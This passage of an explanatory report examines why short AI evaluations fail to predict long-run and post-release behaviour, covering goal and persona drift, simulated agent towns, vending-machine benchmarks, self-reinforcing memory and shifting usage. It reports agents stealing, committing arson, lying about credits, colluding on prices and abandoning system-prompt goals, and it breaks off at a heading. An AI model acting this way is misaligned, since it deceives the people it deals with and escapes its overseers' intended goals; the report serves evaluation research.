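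When the instructions simply stated the profit goal, the four models scored between 0.51 and 0.93. Telling them that profit was their "one and only goal" nearly eliminated the drift. In a harder version, the agent had to pursue a temporary goal before switching to its main one. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 steps of the temporary goal. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong stocks in 240 runs, even after 64 steps and more than 90,000 tokens, though it sometimes failed to sell old ones.

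Arike and colleagues tested whether length alone causes drift by replacing the first phase with a single message of the same length that repeated one token. Drift was much lower in nearly every case, which counts against the idea that instructions have less effect merely because they are far back in the context. In another test, they replaced the agent's earlier replies with random text, and drift increased with the number of replaced replies. They interpret this as evidence that agents copy patterns from the context, but most of the correlations supporting that interpretation were not statistically significant.

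In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the simulation with GPT-4o-mini and seven newer models or model variants. The newer ones showed practically no drift over 30 steps when they worked from the start under pressure. The researchers then took a 30-step run in which GPT-4o-mini had drifted and had each model continue it for ten more steps.

Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash had been stable on their own, but they drifted when they continued a run that had already drifted. Versions that reason before acting did better, but even with reasoning switched on, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash typically identified the right goal and then failed to pursue it fully. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the right goal, and only GPT-5.1 did so when GPT-4o-mini's part of the run included 32 steps of a temporary goal.

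A developer who tested these models from an empty context would have predicted no drift, even after extending the test to 30 steps. The drift depended on what the context contained. This is a practical problem wherever one agent hands work to another or a company upgrades the model mid-task.

Some of the measured drift may come from unclear instructions. The new agent also inherits the old one's stocks, and several models invested new money correctly but kept those stocks. Menon and colleagues therefore added a sentence saying that the whole budget, including existing investments, had to serve the goal. After this change, GPT-5-mini adhered to the goal perfectly, which it had not done before. Most of the other models improved slightly or not at all, and Gemini 2.5 Flash did marginally worse.

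A model's own earlier actions can have the same effect. When the researchers rewrote the system prompt after 15 steps to give the agent the opposite goal, Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing the old goal. The GPT and Gemini models switched at once, and Claude usually did too when reasoning was turned on.

A short test of whether a model obeys its system prompt is a poor substitute for testing with a long context. In another test, Menon and colleagues gave each model one goal in the system prompt and a contradictory one in the user's message. The two GPT-5 models followed the system prompt every time. Qwen3-235B came next, although it was among the models most prone to drift. The Gemini models did very badly, even though they had switched goals reliably in the previous experiment.

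The results also depend on the setting. In a simulated emergency room, where agents had to prioritize a queue of patients, Qwen3-235B was the only model with notable drift after taking over a run under pressure. Menon and colleagues suspect that the simpler choices made recovery easier. OpenAI reports in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) that its models were worse at remembering instructions on long runs, and that training to improve this kept a model aligned for longer.

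### Persona drift

In *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested models deep into a session without rerunning the session. They copied the context from a point in a real coding session, added an unrelated question, recorded the answer and discarded the copy. For comparison, they asked the same question after meaningless filler text of the same length.

The questions concerned the model's persona, meaning its usual manner as an assistant. When asked for its favourite programming language, for example, one model said after filler that it had no preferences, but chose Python after the coding session. A judge model scored each answer from 0 to 3 for how closely it kept to the usual manner. For one long session, 17 of 23 models scored at least 0.30 lower after the real context than after filler.

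Across 57 sessions, the shift was already present a tenth of the way through and then declined mildly. Automatically summarizing the older context made almost no difference. A test with an empty context would miss this shift, but one that included a fairly short period of real work would detect it. Running the session for another thousand steps would add little.

The size of the shift is much less certain. The shift averaged 0.165 across the 57 sessions with the main judge, but five judge models disagreed even about its direction, and their pooled estimate was only about 1% of the scale. The tested models also differed widely, with Claude Opus 5 shifting by 1.20 points and GPT-6 hardly changing.

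The subject of the conversation seems to matter as well. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) tracked models' internal activity over 100 simulated conversations per subject, each of up to 15 turns. The models stayed close to their usual persona when they discussed coding or writing, but drifted far from it in conversations about emotional problems or AI self-awareness. The small effect for coding doesn't necessarily contradict Ding and colleagues' results, because they measured answers to personal questions rather than internal activity during the work.

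Evaluators could use the same copying method for safety tests. With one saved session, they could test every new model at turn 100 by generating only one reply. However, the first 99 replies would come from an older model. As the takeovers from GPT-4o-mini showed, a new model may drift after another model's mistakes even if it would never have made them itself.

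## What happens when agents run for days or weeks

When an agent runs for weeks, events that are no longer in its context can still affect what it does. For example, a mistaken note that it saved on Monday can mislead it on Friday. The agent's actions also change its surroundings. If a shopkeeping agent spends all its money on stock that nobody wants, clearing its context won't bring the money back. Other agents may remember how it treated them and treat it the same way. A test that starts in a fresh environment, with an empty context and no saved notes, misses these effects.

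### Five simulated towns

In *Emergence World*, Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) built a simulated town and let groups of ten AI agents live in it for 15 days. Each agent had a log of past events, a diary, a record of its relationships and more than 120 tools, including ones for punching, stealing and arson. Its energy ran down constantly, and it died if its energy reached zero. Recharging cost credits. Agents could earn these by presenting their achievements to the others for a vote, or they could beg for them or steal them. They could also propose new laws, which needed 70% approval.

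The researchers ran five towns with the same ten roles, rules and starting resources. In four of them, a single model controlled all ten agents. The fifth had three Gemini agents, three Grok, two Claude and two GPT-5-mini. The crime counts below cover successful punches, thefts and arson. They come from *EMERGENCE WORLD*, a summary by Emergence AI, which built the simulation. The numbers of proposals come from Gizmodo's *Researchers Put AI Models in Charge of a Simulated Society*, which wrongly reports the shares of votes in favour as the shares of proposals that passed.

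| Town | Agents alive at the end | Crimes | Proposals | Votes in favour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 0 | 58 | 98% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | 683 | 26 | 73% |
| Mixed | 3 | 352 | 59 | 63% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 (all dead in about 4 days) | 183 | 10 | 80% |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 (all dead within 7 days) | 2 | 2 | no votes |

The Grok and Gemini towns each had roughly 46 crimes a day while they lasted. The GPT-5-mini agents committed almost no crimes but didn't do what they needed to stay alive.

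Agents in the Claude town cast 332 votes, 98% of them in favour, but the voting rules may exaggerate how much the agents agreed. The proposer's vote counted automatically, so a proposal passed as soon as six others backed it, and the town averaged 5.7 votes per proposal. Agents who disagreed may often have been too late to vote.

The Claude town also had the most confirmed deception, despite its lack of crime. In 18 messages, agents claimed to have no credits left when records showed that they did. The mixed town had 12 confirmed deceptive messages, the Gemini town had 5 and the Grok town had 4. These counts are rough, because a lie sent to five agents counts five times and ten surviving agents have more opportunities to lie than agents who all die within four days. A developer who measured only crimes would have missed the deception.

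### The same model in mixed company

Akkil and colleagues also compare the share of each model's actions that broke the rules in its own town with the share in the mixed town.

| Model | Own town | Mixed town |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 5.3% | 4.2% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 4.6% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.4% | 0.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 0.04% |

They conclude that an agent's conduct depends partly on the norms of the agents around it. The tenfold drop for Grok is their best evidence, but the comparison isn't quite fair because Grok played all ten roles in its own town and only three in the mixed one. Agents with different roles behaved very differently. The three Gemini agents in the mixed town ran on the same model and had the same neighbours, yet their rates were 7.8%, 3.1% and 0.6%. Comparing the same three roles in both towns would give a better estimate of how much the other agents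 affected Grok's conduct.

The paper's explanation is also inconsistent. It attributes Grok's improvement to a law-abiding majority, but elsewhere says that the Claude agents lived among a majority that often broke the rules, although this was the same town. In fact, two Gemini agents committed 216 of the 237 violations in the paper's breakdown by agent. (The paper doesn't explain why this total is lower than the 352 crimes in the company's summary.)

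Emergence AI says the Claude agents adopted intimidation and theft when they shared a town with agents running on other models. Only one of the two, Kade, did so. It threatened a Gemini agent that had burned down Kade's home, then stole from that agent twice. In the Claude-only town, the agent with Kade's role committed no violations in 1,826 actions. Kade committed 3 in 4,122, and an agent with that rate would have about a one-in-four chance of committing none in 1,826. The counts are therefore weak evidence that the mixed town changed the agent's behaviour. Kade mentioned the fires in its threat, which is better evidence that its neighbours provoked it.

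Akkil and colleagues ran each version of the town several times and report that overall outcomes were consistent, but their figures come from one representative run of each. They also used the developers' cheaper models to save money.

The setting also resembles a game. Agents had to keep up their influence, and the instructions listed punching and intimidation among the ways to restore it, while also calling physical violence criminal. One role's instructions were to "manufacture productive conflict". An office assistant wouldn't receive instructions like these, so the crime rates aren't estimates of what would happen in commercial use. The researchers also work for the company that built the platform, and Gizmodo points out that the company offers the kind of safety system it recommends in response to the results.

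The study's biggest gap on how long evaluations stay valid is that nobody first gave the models a short test of the same behaviours. If the researchers had measured how often each model stole or lied in an hour-long session, they could have correlated those rates with the rates over 15 days. Without that correlation, or validity coefficient, we don't know how well a short test would have predicted the wide differences between the towns.

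### Simulated and real shops

Business simulations are better for showing how much runs of the same model differ. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) gave each agent $500 and a simulated vending machine with a $2 daily fee. The agent had to find suppliers, order stock and set prices. Each step was easy, but a run could last 2,000 messages and use about 25 million tokens. The agent saw only the latest 30,000 tokens of its history, though it could save notes. The table shows results from five runs per model. The last two columns are averages in simulated days.

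| Model | Average final worth | Worst run | Day sales stopped | Day memory filled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 | 102 | 51 |
| o3-mini | $907 | $369 | 86 | 52 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $594 | $439 | 35 | 33 |
| GPT-4o mini | $582 | $420 | 71 | 57 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | $572 | $476 | 15 | 9 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | $373 | $264 | 8 | 32 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | $338 | $157 | 50 | 47 |
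| GPT-4o | $335 | $266 | 65 | 50 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | $274 | $274 | 25 | 111 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet had by far the best average, but it made money in only three of its five runs and sold nothing in one. A company that runs a single copy gets one of these outcomes rather than the average. Five runs are also too few to estimate the risk, because with two failures in five, the 95% interval for the failure rate is 5% to 85%.

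Failures usually began with a small mistake, such as trying to restock on the morning of the delivery date given in an email, when the goods arrived later that day. The agent only needed to wait a few hours. In Claude 3.5 Sonnet's shortest run, it instead declared the business closed and reported the continuing $2 fee to the FBI as a crime. In o3-mini's worst run, the agent began describing its tool calls instead of making them, and continued for about 1,300 messages.

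Backlund and Petersson doubt that a full memory explains these failures, because the day it filled and the day sales stopped have a correlation of only 0.17 across the nine models. Excluding Gemini 2.0 Pro, whose memory filled unusually late, raises the correlation to 0.81. Even that wouldn't show that a full memory causes failure, because an agent that sends more messages per simulated day both fills its memory and reaches the 2,000-message limit on an earlier day.

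Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept selling for 51 days on average after its memory filled, while Claude 3.5 Haiku usually stopped 24 days before its memory filled. In a separate experiment, GPT-4o mini did worse with a larger memory, and its sales still declined with a limit of only 10,000 tokens. Failures in these runs don't seem to require a full memory, so an evaluator can't assume that an agent is safe until its memory fills.

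Newer models than these have run more demanding versions of the business. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a successor that lasts a full simulated year and includes suppliers who try to cheat the agent. Its headline score is again an average of five runs. In a competitive version, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026), Claude Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182. Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 coordinated prices by email, and GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price but soon sold below it. In a talk published by AI Engineer (2026), a founder of Andon Labs, which created Vending-Bench, says that after earlier runs with Claude Opus 4.6, the team became more interested in the agents' methods than in their profits. A profit score can't show whether an agent earned its money through misconduct, and may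 reward it for doing so.

Simple software can still beat capable agents at this kind of work. *AutoVend* (2026) is a benchmark in which agents manage a network of machines supplied from a shared warehouse. Four of the five agents did worse than a program that restocked by fixed rules.

Real shops are harder to learn from because their owners keep improving them. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) describes seven machines that AI agents manage in company offices. In Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), a modified Claude called Claudius ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office. In the first phase, it lost money and let employees talk it into selling tungsten cubes at a loss. At one point it also claimed to be a human in a blue blazer. It returned to normal later that day for unknown reasons, so a weekly check could easily have missed the episode.

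Anthropic decided it would not hire Claudius on this record. The record would have been a poor forecast of the second phase, when weeks with losses largely disappeared. By then Anthropic had given the agent customer-management software and opened more shops, and it kept changing the set-up throughout. The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence* also credits stronger models for the improvement, and reports that people could still manipulate the agent. The early results went out of date mostly because Anthropic changed the system, so the experiment can't show how an unchanged Claudius would have done after six months.

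### Memory and tools that agents write themselves

An agent's behavior can also change because of what it saves to memory. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) studies agents that save interactions that earned good feedback and look up similar ones when a new request arrives. It compares how often the same models respond unsafely with and without this memory.

Good feedback is a risky basis for choosing memories, because people sometimes reward an agent for breaking the rules. Suppose a customer service agent grants refunds against company policy in 2% of cases. It saves every case that gets a top rating, and customers give top ratings to 90% of the improper refunds but only 30% of the other cases. The share of improper refunds among the saved cases is then

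0.02 × 0.9 / (0.02 × 0.9 + 0.98 × 0.3) ≈ 5.8%.

Improper refunds are three times as likely as other cases to get a top rating. If the agent goes on to grant them as often as its saved cases do, the odds of an improper refund triple with each round of saving, and the rate rises from 2% to 6%, then 16%, then 36%. A real agent would probably not copy its memory this closely, since its training would still pull it towards the policy, but a test of a fresh copy would miss any increase.

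*Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) suggests that agents rely too much, and uncritically, on past experience. It also finds that models that train themselves on their own output can become less safe even when that output contains nothing explicitly harmful, so removing harmful examples would not be enough to prevent the decline. Adding a step to the scaffold that merged several answers into one also sometimes raised the share of unsafe results, though an instruction to consider safety when merging them helped.

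Tools that agents write for themselves pose a different problem, because a tool that is harmless in one task may be dangerous in another. An agent might write a script that emails a file to the whole office, use it to send the lunch menu, and later use it to send a file of salaries. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* tests agents on reusing tools in sensitive tasks, and on whether they adopt malicious code from public repositories. *Your Agent May Misevolve* recommends automatic safety checks on new tools but doesn't test them. Emergence World provides almost no evidence on the risks of reusing tools, since its agents created only two and used them nine times in total.

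The number of saved cases or new tools is a better unit than days for measuring this kind of change.

### Predicting a run from its first days

Developers may be able to predict a long run from its first days, even if they can't predict it from a short test. Akkil and colleagues think this is feasible because their towns had clearly diverged within the first week. The table shows running totals of actions that an automated classifier flagged as violations. These totals are higher than the crime counts because they include attempts, mentions of crimes and suspected lies. The log covers 17 calendar dates.

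| Town | Day 1 | Day 7 | Day 9 | Day 17 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 0 | 0 | 0 | 29 |
| Gemini | 14 | 249 | 399 | 1,018 |
| Mixed | 5 | 127 | 205 | 600 |
| Grok | 51 | 414 | 414 | 414 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | 23 | 23 | 23 |

The three towns that survived ranked in the same order by number of flags after the first week as they did at the end, but their first-week rates did not accurately predict the final totals. If the Gemini and mixed towns had continued at those rates, they would have ended with about 605 and 308 flags, roughly 40% and 50% below their actual totals.

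The Claude town had no flags in its first nine days and 29 in the next eight, all for deception, so the first nine days poorly predicted the rest of the run. Eleven of the flags came from experiments in which agents openly planned to spread false claims and study the response. Akkil and colleagues group the 29 flags into about six episodes. If six independent episodes were equally likely on any of the 17 dates, the chance of all six falling on the last eight would be about 1%. Deception therefore probably became more likely as the run went on, or one episode encouraged the next.

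An observer also could not have told from the crime record that the GPT-5-mini town was about to die out. On the first day, that record looked exactly like the Claude town's. The observer would have had to watch the agents' energy instead.

A week may also be too long to wait. The Grok agents were dead within a week, although their town already stood out on the first day. Emergence AI argues that such societies collapse suddenly, so monitoring may be too slow to prevent it. That argument and the paper's optimistic view of early warnings can both be right only if the signs appear well before the collapse, which nobody has shown.

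In Vending-Bench, early failure predicts later performance better than early success does. Agents that went off course rarely recovered, so a run in trouble after two weeks would probably end badly, although one Gemini 2.0 Flash agent did recover after hundreds of useless messages. But o3-mini did well at first and then stopped making progress, so a good first month did not guarantee a good sixth month. If agents follow the simplex pattern found in human performance, where correlations weaken as the time between measurements grows, the first week should predict the second week much better than it predicts the tenth.

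Testing the value of early observation would require many runs of each model from the same starting point. If every Grok town collapses, an observer who knows the model's name can predict the outcome without watching. Early observation adds information beyond the model's name only when it helps distinguish runs of the same model, as it might with the five runs of Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

The researchers would also have to choose the early measures in advance and use them to predict only what happens afterwards. Day 7 totals are bound to correlate with day 17 totals to some extent, because the later totals include the earlier ones. The researchers would also need a rule for handling runs that end early. The Grok town had no more violations after day 6 because no agents were left. The mixed town's crime count levelled off at about the time that seven of its agents died, and those deaths are a simpler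 explanation than the growing restraint that Akkil and colleagues suggest.

Such a study would have to be much larger than the existing ones. If ten runs showed a correlation of 0.6 between early and later conduct, the 95% interval would be from about −0.05 to 0.89. With fifty runs, it would be 0.39 to 0.75. The runs could take place at the same time, so the study need not last longer than a single run, though it would cost fifty times as much. The researchers would also have to let some runs go wrong without stepping in, which is acceptable in a simulated town but not in a business with real customers.

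## Changing users, uses and software after release

A model can behave exactly as it did in testing and still misbehave more often after release, because people start having different conversations with it. Suppose an assistant gives bad answers in 2% of conversations about drug doses and in 0.01% of all others. If s is the share of conversations about doses, the overall rate is

R = s × 2% + (1 − s) × 0.01%.

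If doses come up in 1% of conversations, R is about 30 per 100,000. If that share grows to 5%, R rises to about 110. A developer who repeats the original test will still get 2% and 0.01%, even though bad answers have become nearly four times as common.

In this example, the developer can update the overall figure of 30 without testing the model again, by measuring how common each kind of conversation has become and redoing the sum. This works only for the kinds of conversation that the original test covered, and only if the model's behavior within each kind hasn't changed. The developer must also have kept the separate rates, not just the overall figure.

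A change in the mix can also reverse the ranking of two models. In the table, model A is the assistant described above, and model B fails in 1% of conversations about doses and 0.03% of others.

| Share of conversations about doses | Model A: failures per 100,000 | Model B: failures per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 30 | 40 |
| 2% | 50 | 49 |
| 5% | 110 | 79 |

The ranking changes because each model is better at a different kind of conversation. If B had the lower rate in both kinds, it would stay ahead whatever the mix of conversations.

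### How much the uses have changed

Researchers have measured large changes in what people use chatbots for. Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) found in *How People Use ChatGPT* that non-work messages grew from 53% to more than 70% of use on consumer accounts. The table's dates and exact final percentage for this change come from TechSpot, and its figures on users' names come from OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT*. The figures for the chatbot Claude.ai come from the March 2026 edition of Anthropic's Economic Index, and those for its coding agent, Claude Code, come from Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026).

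| Measure | Start | End | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT messages unrelated to work | 53% | 73% | June 2024 to June 2025 |
| ChatGPT users with typically feminine names | 37% | 52% | January 2024 to July 2025 |
| Claude.ai conversations for personal use | 35% | 42% | November 2025 to February 2026 |
| Claude.ai conversations for coursework | 19% | 12% | November 2025 to February 2026 |
| Claude Code sessions spent fixing code | 33% | 19% | October 2025 to April 2026 |
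| Claude Code sessions spent operating software | 14% | 21% | October 2025 to April 2026 |

Changes in such broad categories may matter less than they seem. If ChatGPT misbehaved twice as often in messages unrelated to work, the growth in their share from 53% to 73% would raise its overall rate of misbehavior by only 13%. If it misbehaved ten times as often in those messages, the overall rate would rise by 31%. In the drug-dose example, a much smaller change in the mix nearly quadrupled the rate because the failure rates differed by a factor of 200.

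A developer should therefore mostly watch for growth in rare, risky uses, but the published categories are usually too broad to show it. In one of the few exceptions, Anthropic reports that sales outreach and financial trading each at least doubled in three months as a share of Claude's use in automated software. Anthropic chose these examples because they had grown, so they don't show how fast a typical rare use grows.

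Some changes last only days. In a later edition of the index, Anthropic (2026) finds that personal use rises from around 35% of conversations on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends, about twice the change between November and February. Requests about tax were eight times as common on April 14, the day before the US filing deadline, as on an average day in May, and they had dropped sharply two days later. Part of the fall in coursework was also seasonal, because students in some countries were on holiday in February. A developer who compares one week in November with one week in February can easily mistake the effect of a school holiday for a longer-term change in use.

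A new feature can also change what people use a model for. After the release of a new image tool in April 2026, messages about images and other media grew to 7.8% of ChatGPT use, according to OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026). The same analysis finds that people over 35 increased their share of messages by more than 10 percentage points in a year in France and Czechia. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that most active users now write mainly in a language other than English. An English-only evaluation therefore leaves out the main language of most active users.

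Existing users change their habits as well. Six months after signing up, people send 50% more messages a day and have tried twice as many kinds of task. (The second figure is a running total, which can't fall, so it doesn't show that their typical request has changed.)

### The same model with different users

The same request can turn out differently depending on who makes it. Anthropic found that conversations by people who had signed up for Claude at least six months earlier were about 5 percentage points more likely to succeed than those by newer users. The gap was about 3 points among people doing the same narrowly defined task, and about 4 after Anthropic also controlled for the model, country and type of use.

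This may mean that people get better at using Claude, or that those who had poor results in their first months left and so dropped out of the comparison. The distinction matters less for a forecast, because an influx of new users would lower the success rate either way.

The differences are larger in Claude Code. There was firm evidence of success, such as passing tests, in 15% of sessions where the user seemed to be a novice at the task and in 28% to 33% of sessions where the user had at least intermediate expertise. If novices grew from 10% to 30% of sessions and the success rate for everyone else stayed at 30%, the overall rate would fall from 28.5% to 25.5% without any change in the agent.

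The real effect of expertise may be smaller, because Claude rated both the user's expertise and the outcome from the same transcript. One sign of low expertise was that Claude tended to correct the user, so Claude could mistake a user for a novice when the session went badly for some other reason.

Users also supervise agents differently as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) finds that people with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions let it act without approving each step in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, this rises to more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupt it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. An evaluator who assumes a person approves every command will therefore be wrong about more sessions as the same customers gain experience.

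### How much longer agents run

Anthropic also measured how long each Claude Code turn lasts, from the user's instruction until Claude Code stops working. The median was around 45 seconds and hardly changed, but the longest 0.1% of turns went from lasting more than about 25 minutes in late September 2025 to more than about 45 minutes by early January 2026.

This increase was smooth across model releases. Anthropic suggests that users came to trust the agent more and gave it more ambitious work, and that the product improved. If so, a developer that runs new evaluations only when it releases a model will miss much of the growth in run length.

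After mid-January the longest turns got somewhat shorter, while the number of Claude Code users doubled by mid-February. An influx of new users can have this effect even if existing users' tasks stay the same length. Suppose existing users start a million turns a week, and 1,000 of them last more than 45 minutes. New users then add a million short turns. The share of turns longer than 45 minutes halves, from 0.1% to 0.05%, so the 99.9th percentile of turn length falls. But there are still 1,000 long turns a week, and each can go as badly as before. Developers should therefore count long turns as well as tracking percentiles.

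Tasks for Codex, OpenAI's agent for coding and other office work, also seem to be getting longer. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) reports a nearly tenfold rise since the start of 2026 in the share of individual users who ask for at least one task that would take an experienced person more than eight hours. *How agents are transforming work* (OpenAI, 2026) puts the share at 25.6% in May. A language model estimated the hours of human work from the transcripts.

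"At least one" is an awkward measure because it rises when people make more requests. If 1% of requests are for such long tasks, a user who makes 3 requests has a 3% chance of asking for at least one long task, and a user who makes 30 has a 26% chance. Heavier use alone could therefore produce a ninefold rise. The share of requests that are for long tasks would be a better guide to how long an evaluation's tasks should be.

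Figures for total running time need similar care. In June 2026, OpenAI employees at the 99th percentile ran about 71 hours of Codex work a day, 88% more than in early April. That is equivalent to roughly three agents working around the clock, but it could consist of hundreds of short runs. Over the same study period, daily totals at the 99th percentile grew by about 25% for business customers and 50% for individuals.

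### Changes to the system itself

The product people use in June may also differ from the one the developer tested in January. Developers rewrite the system prompt, connect new tools, add memory and adjust the filters that block bad replies. If a change reduces the share of bad replies that a filter blocks from 90% to 80%, users will see twice as many, even though the model produces no more than before.

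Customers also make their own changes. Codex users can add "skills", reusable instructions that may come with software or connections to other services. Johnston and colleagues find that the share of weekly users who used at least one skill rose from 5.4% on March 1, 2026, to 26.6% by June 11. Much of the growth came from plugins and from custom skills that OpenAI doesn't distribute, such as a team's own routine for writing reports. OpenAI can't test each of these before release because many don't exist yet.

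A developer can also replace the model without changing the product's name. The best-known study of this, now old, is *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), which compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% to 51%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 50% to 76%. On 50 easy programming problems, the share of GPT-4's answers that ran and passed the tests fell from 52% to 10%.

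The programming result depended on formatting. In June, GPT-4 put extra marks around its code, and the testing site rejected them. When Chen and colleagues tested only the code, GPT-4 scored 52% in March and 70% in June. The update was therefore an improvement for people who copied the code out of a chat window, but a serious failure for companies whose software ran the reply directly.

AI as Normal Technology's *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* raised this objection to the first version of the study, which hadn't checked whether the code was correct. It also noted that all the numbers in the original arithmetic test were prime. Its own test with composite numbers found that the March version nearly always answered "prime" and the June version nearly always answered "composite". It concluded that GPT-4's behaviour had changed but that there was no evidence of lost ability.

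Chen and colleagues then added 500 composite numbers, and the 84% and 51% come from this larger test. On it, the March version looks much better than guessing. The two results are compatible because the critics had removed every composite with a factor below 30, while more than four in five composites in the study's range are divisible by 2, 3 or 5. The March version probably identified the easy composites and guessed "prime" for the rest.

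An average score can also hide changes in individual answers. On questions from a US medical exam, GPT-4's accuracy fell by only about 4 percentage points, but 12% of its answers changed. GPT-4 also directly answered 21% of a set of sensitive questions in March and 5% in June, while GPT-3.5 went from 2% to 8%. Someone who relied on the March results in June would have been too pessimistic about GPT-4 and too optimistic about GPT-3.5.

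Some differences appear even without an update, because models answer partly at random. When Chen and colleagues ran the same version of GPT-3.5 twice on an opinion survey, 3% to 7% of its answers changed, compared with 27% between the March and June versions. Measuring this randomness requires rerunning the old version, and OpenAI kept each of these versions available for only a limited time.

### Prediction models that stayed the same for years

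Language models rarely stay unchanged long enough to show the effects of several years of changing use. Hospitals, which use statistical models to estimate each patient's risk of a complication, have longer records, so researchers can apply an old model to many years of later patients.

In *Calibration drift in regression and machine learning models for acute kidney injury* (2017), Davis and colleagues used 2003 admissions to US veterans' hospitals to build seven models that predict acute kidney injury, then tested them on patients from the next nine years. They measured discrimination, which is how well a model ranks patients by risk, and calibration, which is how closely the predicted risks match how often the injury occurs. For example, if a model is well calibrated, about 10% of the patients it gives a 10% risk go on to have the injury.

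All seven models ranked patients well throughout the nine years, but their calibration declined as they came to overestimate the risk. The overestimate kept growing in the regression models but stayed small in the random forest and the neural network, which can fit more complicated patterns. Davis and colleagues linked the growing overestimates to changes in how common kidney injury was. They advised hospitals to update models when performance drifts quickly, not only on a fixed yearly schedule.

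Some changes damage the ranking, while others damage only the calibration. In an invented example, a model correctly estimates three patients' risks at 4%, 8% and 20%.

| What changes | True risks afterwards | Ranking | Calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better care halves everyone's risk | 2%, 4%, 10% | still correct | every prediction is twice too high |
| A new drug protects only the patient at highest risk | 4%, 8%, 3% | wrong | wrong for that patient |
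| The hospital admits more patients like the third | 4%, 8%, 20% | still correct | still correct |

In the last row, the model is still right about every patient, but a manager who used last year's total to forecast this year's would expect too few injuries. This is the same error as using the 30 failures per 100,000 after conversations about drug doses have become more common. (If a hospital starts to admit only patients with nearly equal risks, measures of ranking will also fall, through the same range restriction as in hiring.)

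A sudden change in patients can make an existing alert threshold impractical within weeks. Wong and colleagues reported in 2021 on a widely used model that warns staff about sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. When Covid-19 arrived, its daily alerts across 24 US hospitals rose by 43%, even though the hospitals had 35% fewer patients. The share of patients who set off an alert more than doubled, from 9% to 21%. Many of these patients were probably very ill, so the alerts weren't necessarily mistaken. But a hospital that had based its staffing on the old number of alerts would have planned for far too few.

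The broadest study outside medicine is *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, which Vela and colleagues published in 2022. They trained four types of model on 32 datasets from healthcare operations, transport, finance and weather, and measured their errors as the time since training increased. Performance got worse in 91% of the 128 combinations of model and dataset. Some models declined gradually, while others worked well for a long time and then failed abruptly. The 91% figure doesn't measure how much performance fell, so it can't be turned into a rate of loss per year. The abrupt failures are a reason to be careful with any such rate, since a smooth curve fitted to the months before them would not have predicted them.

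The old models in the hospital studies correspond to old evaluations of a language model, since those models forecast patients' health and an evaluation forecasts the language model's conduct. The results are therefore not evidence that language models themselves get worse with age. Davis and colleagues found that the predicted level went wrong while the ranking held, and this pattern may carry over. If it does, a developer might still be able to use last year's evaluation to tell which of two models is safer, even after it has stopped giving the right failure rate for either. Models A and B above show that relying on this is risky when each model is better at a different kind of conversation.

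Product changes also make a language model's performance harder to track than that of a hospital's prediction model. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) lists new tools, major product changes, world events and seasons as reasons past conversations may not match future ones, and finds that such changes contribute to its forecast errors. A model that predicts kidney injury receives the same few measurements year after year, and the hospital eventually records whether each patient had the injury. Developers often have no comparable record of whether a chatbot's advice was right, so they can miss a decline that a hospital would see in its patient records.

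## Forecasts checked against behaviour after release

A developer can check how well a test forecasts behaviour by recording the forecast before release and comparing it with what the model then does. OpenAI has done this with deployment simulation, in which a new model responds to recent real conversations that users had with an older one. This is the closest AI studies have come to the hiring research that compares test scores with later job performance.

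### How the simulation works

Williams and colleagues take ChatGPT conversations with the model already in use, pick users' messages at random and delete everything after each chosen message. The new model then writes the next reply. For example, if a user asked GPT-5.2 to check a budget after four earlier exchanges, GPT-5.4 receives those exchanges and the request, then writes its own reply.

An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody is tracking yet. A grader model then checks the replies for each known kind. For GPT-5.4 there were 20 known kinds, including hateful content, made-up facts and lies about what a tool had returned. If 25 in 100,000 simulated replies contain hateful content, the forecast is 25 per 100,000. The researchers freeze the forecasts and grading instructions, then run the same graders on the new model's real conversations after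 release.

The study draws on about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. It leaves out business accounts, temporary chats, conversations with attached files and use through other companies' software, so the forecasts don't cover them.

For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues compared the forecasts with conversations from 7 to 21 days after release. A forecast that passes this check has held for three weeks, which is little evidence that it will still be accurate after six months.

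The researchers registered their first forecasts on March 6, 2026, before GPT-5.4 was released. After the release, they made the simulation more realistic and filed new forecasts on April 20, a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The main results use this second set, which the researchers couldn't have fitted to the outcomes. But these forecasts came too late for OpenAI to use in deciding whether to release the model.

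### How accurate the forecasts were

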